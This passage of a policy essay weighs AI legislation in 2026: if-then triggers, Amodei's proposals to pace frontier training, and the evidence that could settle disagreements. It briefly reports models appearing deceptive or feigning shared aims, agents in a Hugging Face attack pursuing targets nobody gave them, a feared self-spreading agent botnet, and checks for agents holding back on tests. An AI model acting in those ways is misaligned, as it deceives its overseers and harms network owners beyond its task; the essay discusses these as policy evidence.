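A parliament can repeal a trigger as easily as any other law, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when its conditions are met, because the developer will have already paid to build the model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Karnofsky had foreseen this difficulty and suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that applies if a rival that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable model.

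People can also reinterpret the condition. *Retroactive if then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the triggers a cautious person might have set in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done these things or nearly done them, and that companies should pause as if they had promised to.

The argument is too hasty, because nobody made those promises, and anyone choosing triggers afterwards can pick ones that have already been met. Researchers may also have learned since 2020 that some of this behaviour is less dangerous than it sounded. But without a written definition, nobody can tell whether people have learned something or merely got used to the behaviour. Legislators should therefore record the reasoning behind a trigger along with the trigger, so that a later parliament that wants to cancel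 it has to say which part of the reasoning was wrong.

If parliament must pass a new law once the trigger fires, it could still choose not to act. If the stricter rule takes effect automatically, its opponents need a new law to stop it. In the United States, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate would then make the rule harder to repeal. An official would still have to declare that the condition had been met, and a government that disliked the rule could decline to do so. An independent investigator with a deadline for publishing its finding would make that harder, though not impossible. Legislators can delay even a rule with a fixed start date, as the European Union did with its high-risk duties.

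### Waiting, preparing and restricting in 2026

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 newsletter proposal by a former US official, is a well-developed case for waiting. He would rely on the courts to compensate people for harm, require the largest developers to disclose how they test for dangers, and bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. So he too would collect evidence while waiting, and he sets an end date. His proposal is easier to defend than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Amodei objected that such a ban, without a federal plan, would leave nobody able to act, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

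In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement calls for preparation, and thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that people could sign it even if they thought there was not yet enough evidence to slow down.

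The signatories disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

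Amodei has moved from preparing towards restricting. Until 2026 his company mostly supported disclosure laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June he wanted mandatory tests and a government power to block models, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could endanger banks and critical infrastructure. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets that nobody had given them.

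He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the AI systems of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the models discussed earlier, he believes waiting has become a productive way to learn because current systems are worth studying.

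At the end of November, Amodei (2026), who still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One, an if-then commitment with legal force, would let authorities stop the training or release of a model that reached a certain capability without the matching protections (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Another would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

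Ninety days is enough for many computer tests but not for a study like the laboratory trial on novices, whose results came out about six months after the trial ended. The power to extend the wait is therefore essential. Amodei's proposal would be stronger if it said which findings would end the wait.

Readers may also discount his views because of his position. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, according to a Greek newspaper report (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026), and strict rules could burden its rivals. But a six-week delay to its next model also has some downside for the company.

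Others think his plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. President Trump rejected the slowdown altogether in September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration does accept some restrictions. It ordered two Anthropic models withdrawn from foreigners in June and signed the voluntary accord in September. But Trump's objection to a slowdown is about rivals, so stronger evidence that the models are dangerous would not answer it.

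### What would change their minds

The most obvious disagreement is over how likely severe harm is. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. Amodei has made a prediction that people can partly check. In September he feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like those in the July attack could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

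Testers could build an isolated copy of a large network, with professional defenders, and see whether agents spread through it and survive attempts to remove them. If agents did so repeatedly without being told to, reasonable people who want to wait should stop considering the danger speculative. If much more capable agents were still failing in late 2027, and evaluators with full access found no sign that the agents were holding back, Amodei should lower his estimate. A year without a disaster would be much weaker evidence for lowering it.

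People also disagree about how fast AI is becoming entrenched. Those who would wait can point to June 2026, when the government got hosted models withdrawn within days of launch. They would have reason to worry if a government tried to withdraw a model after a year of wide use and hospitals or banks could not manage without it. If such a withdrawal went smoothly, people who want restrictions now would have less reason to hurry over hosted models, but no less reason to hurry over published weights.

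AI models can also become entrenched inside the companies that develop them, as developers come to rely on their newest model to build the next. Anthropic's 14-day trial could provide evidence of this. If research there nearly stops during the wait, developers already depend on the models, and a longer wait will be harder to impose each year. If research barely slows, legislators have more time to act.

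The third crux is whether governments can still act if they wait. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set common standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time. Those who would wait to regulate are relying on Congress to respond once danger is clear. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, it had passed no binding law in response, which should somewhat reduce confidence in Congress to do so.

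If another serious incident in 2027 also led to no binding rules, one of the main arguments for waiting would no longer hold. But many people who want restrictions now could accept preparation instead if Congress passed a law with automatic triggers and an agency showed in a drill that it could stop a model within days.

Finally, people disagree about what foreign rivals would do. Amodei shares part of Trump's concern, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China while seeking an agreement with it. In the first response, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, Alberto reports.

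The length of the American lead matters here. The best private models are four to eight months ahead of downloadable ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every new generation by the full 90 days and nobody else slowed down, that lead would be gone after two or three generations. This is close to the worst case, because the proposed wait bars only one use of a new model, and developers who copy the leaders would slow down with them. Amodei should reconsider if Chinese developers gain on the leading models during the wait without copying them. An opponent who cares only about the race should reconsider if the lead holds steady through several such waits, or if China accepts a limit that American inspectors can check.
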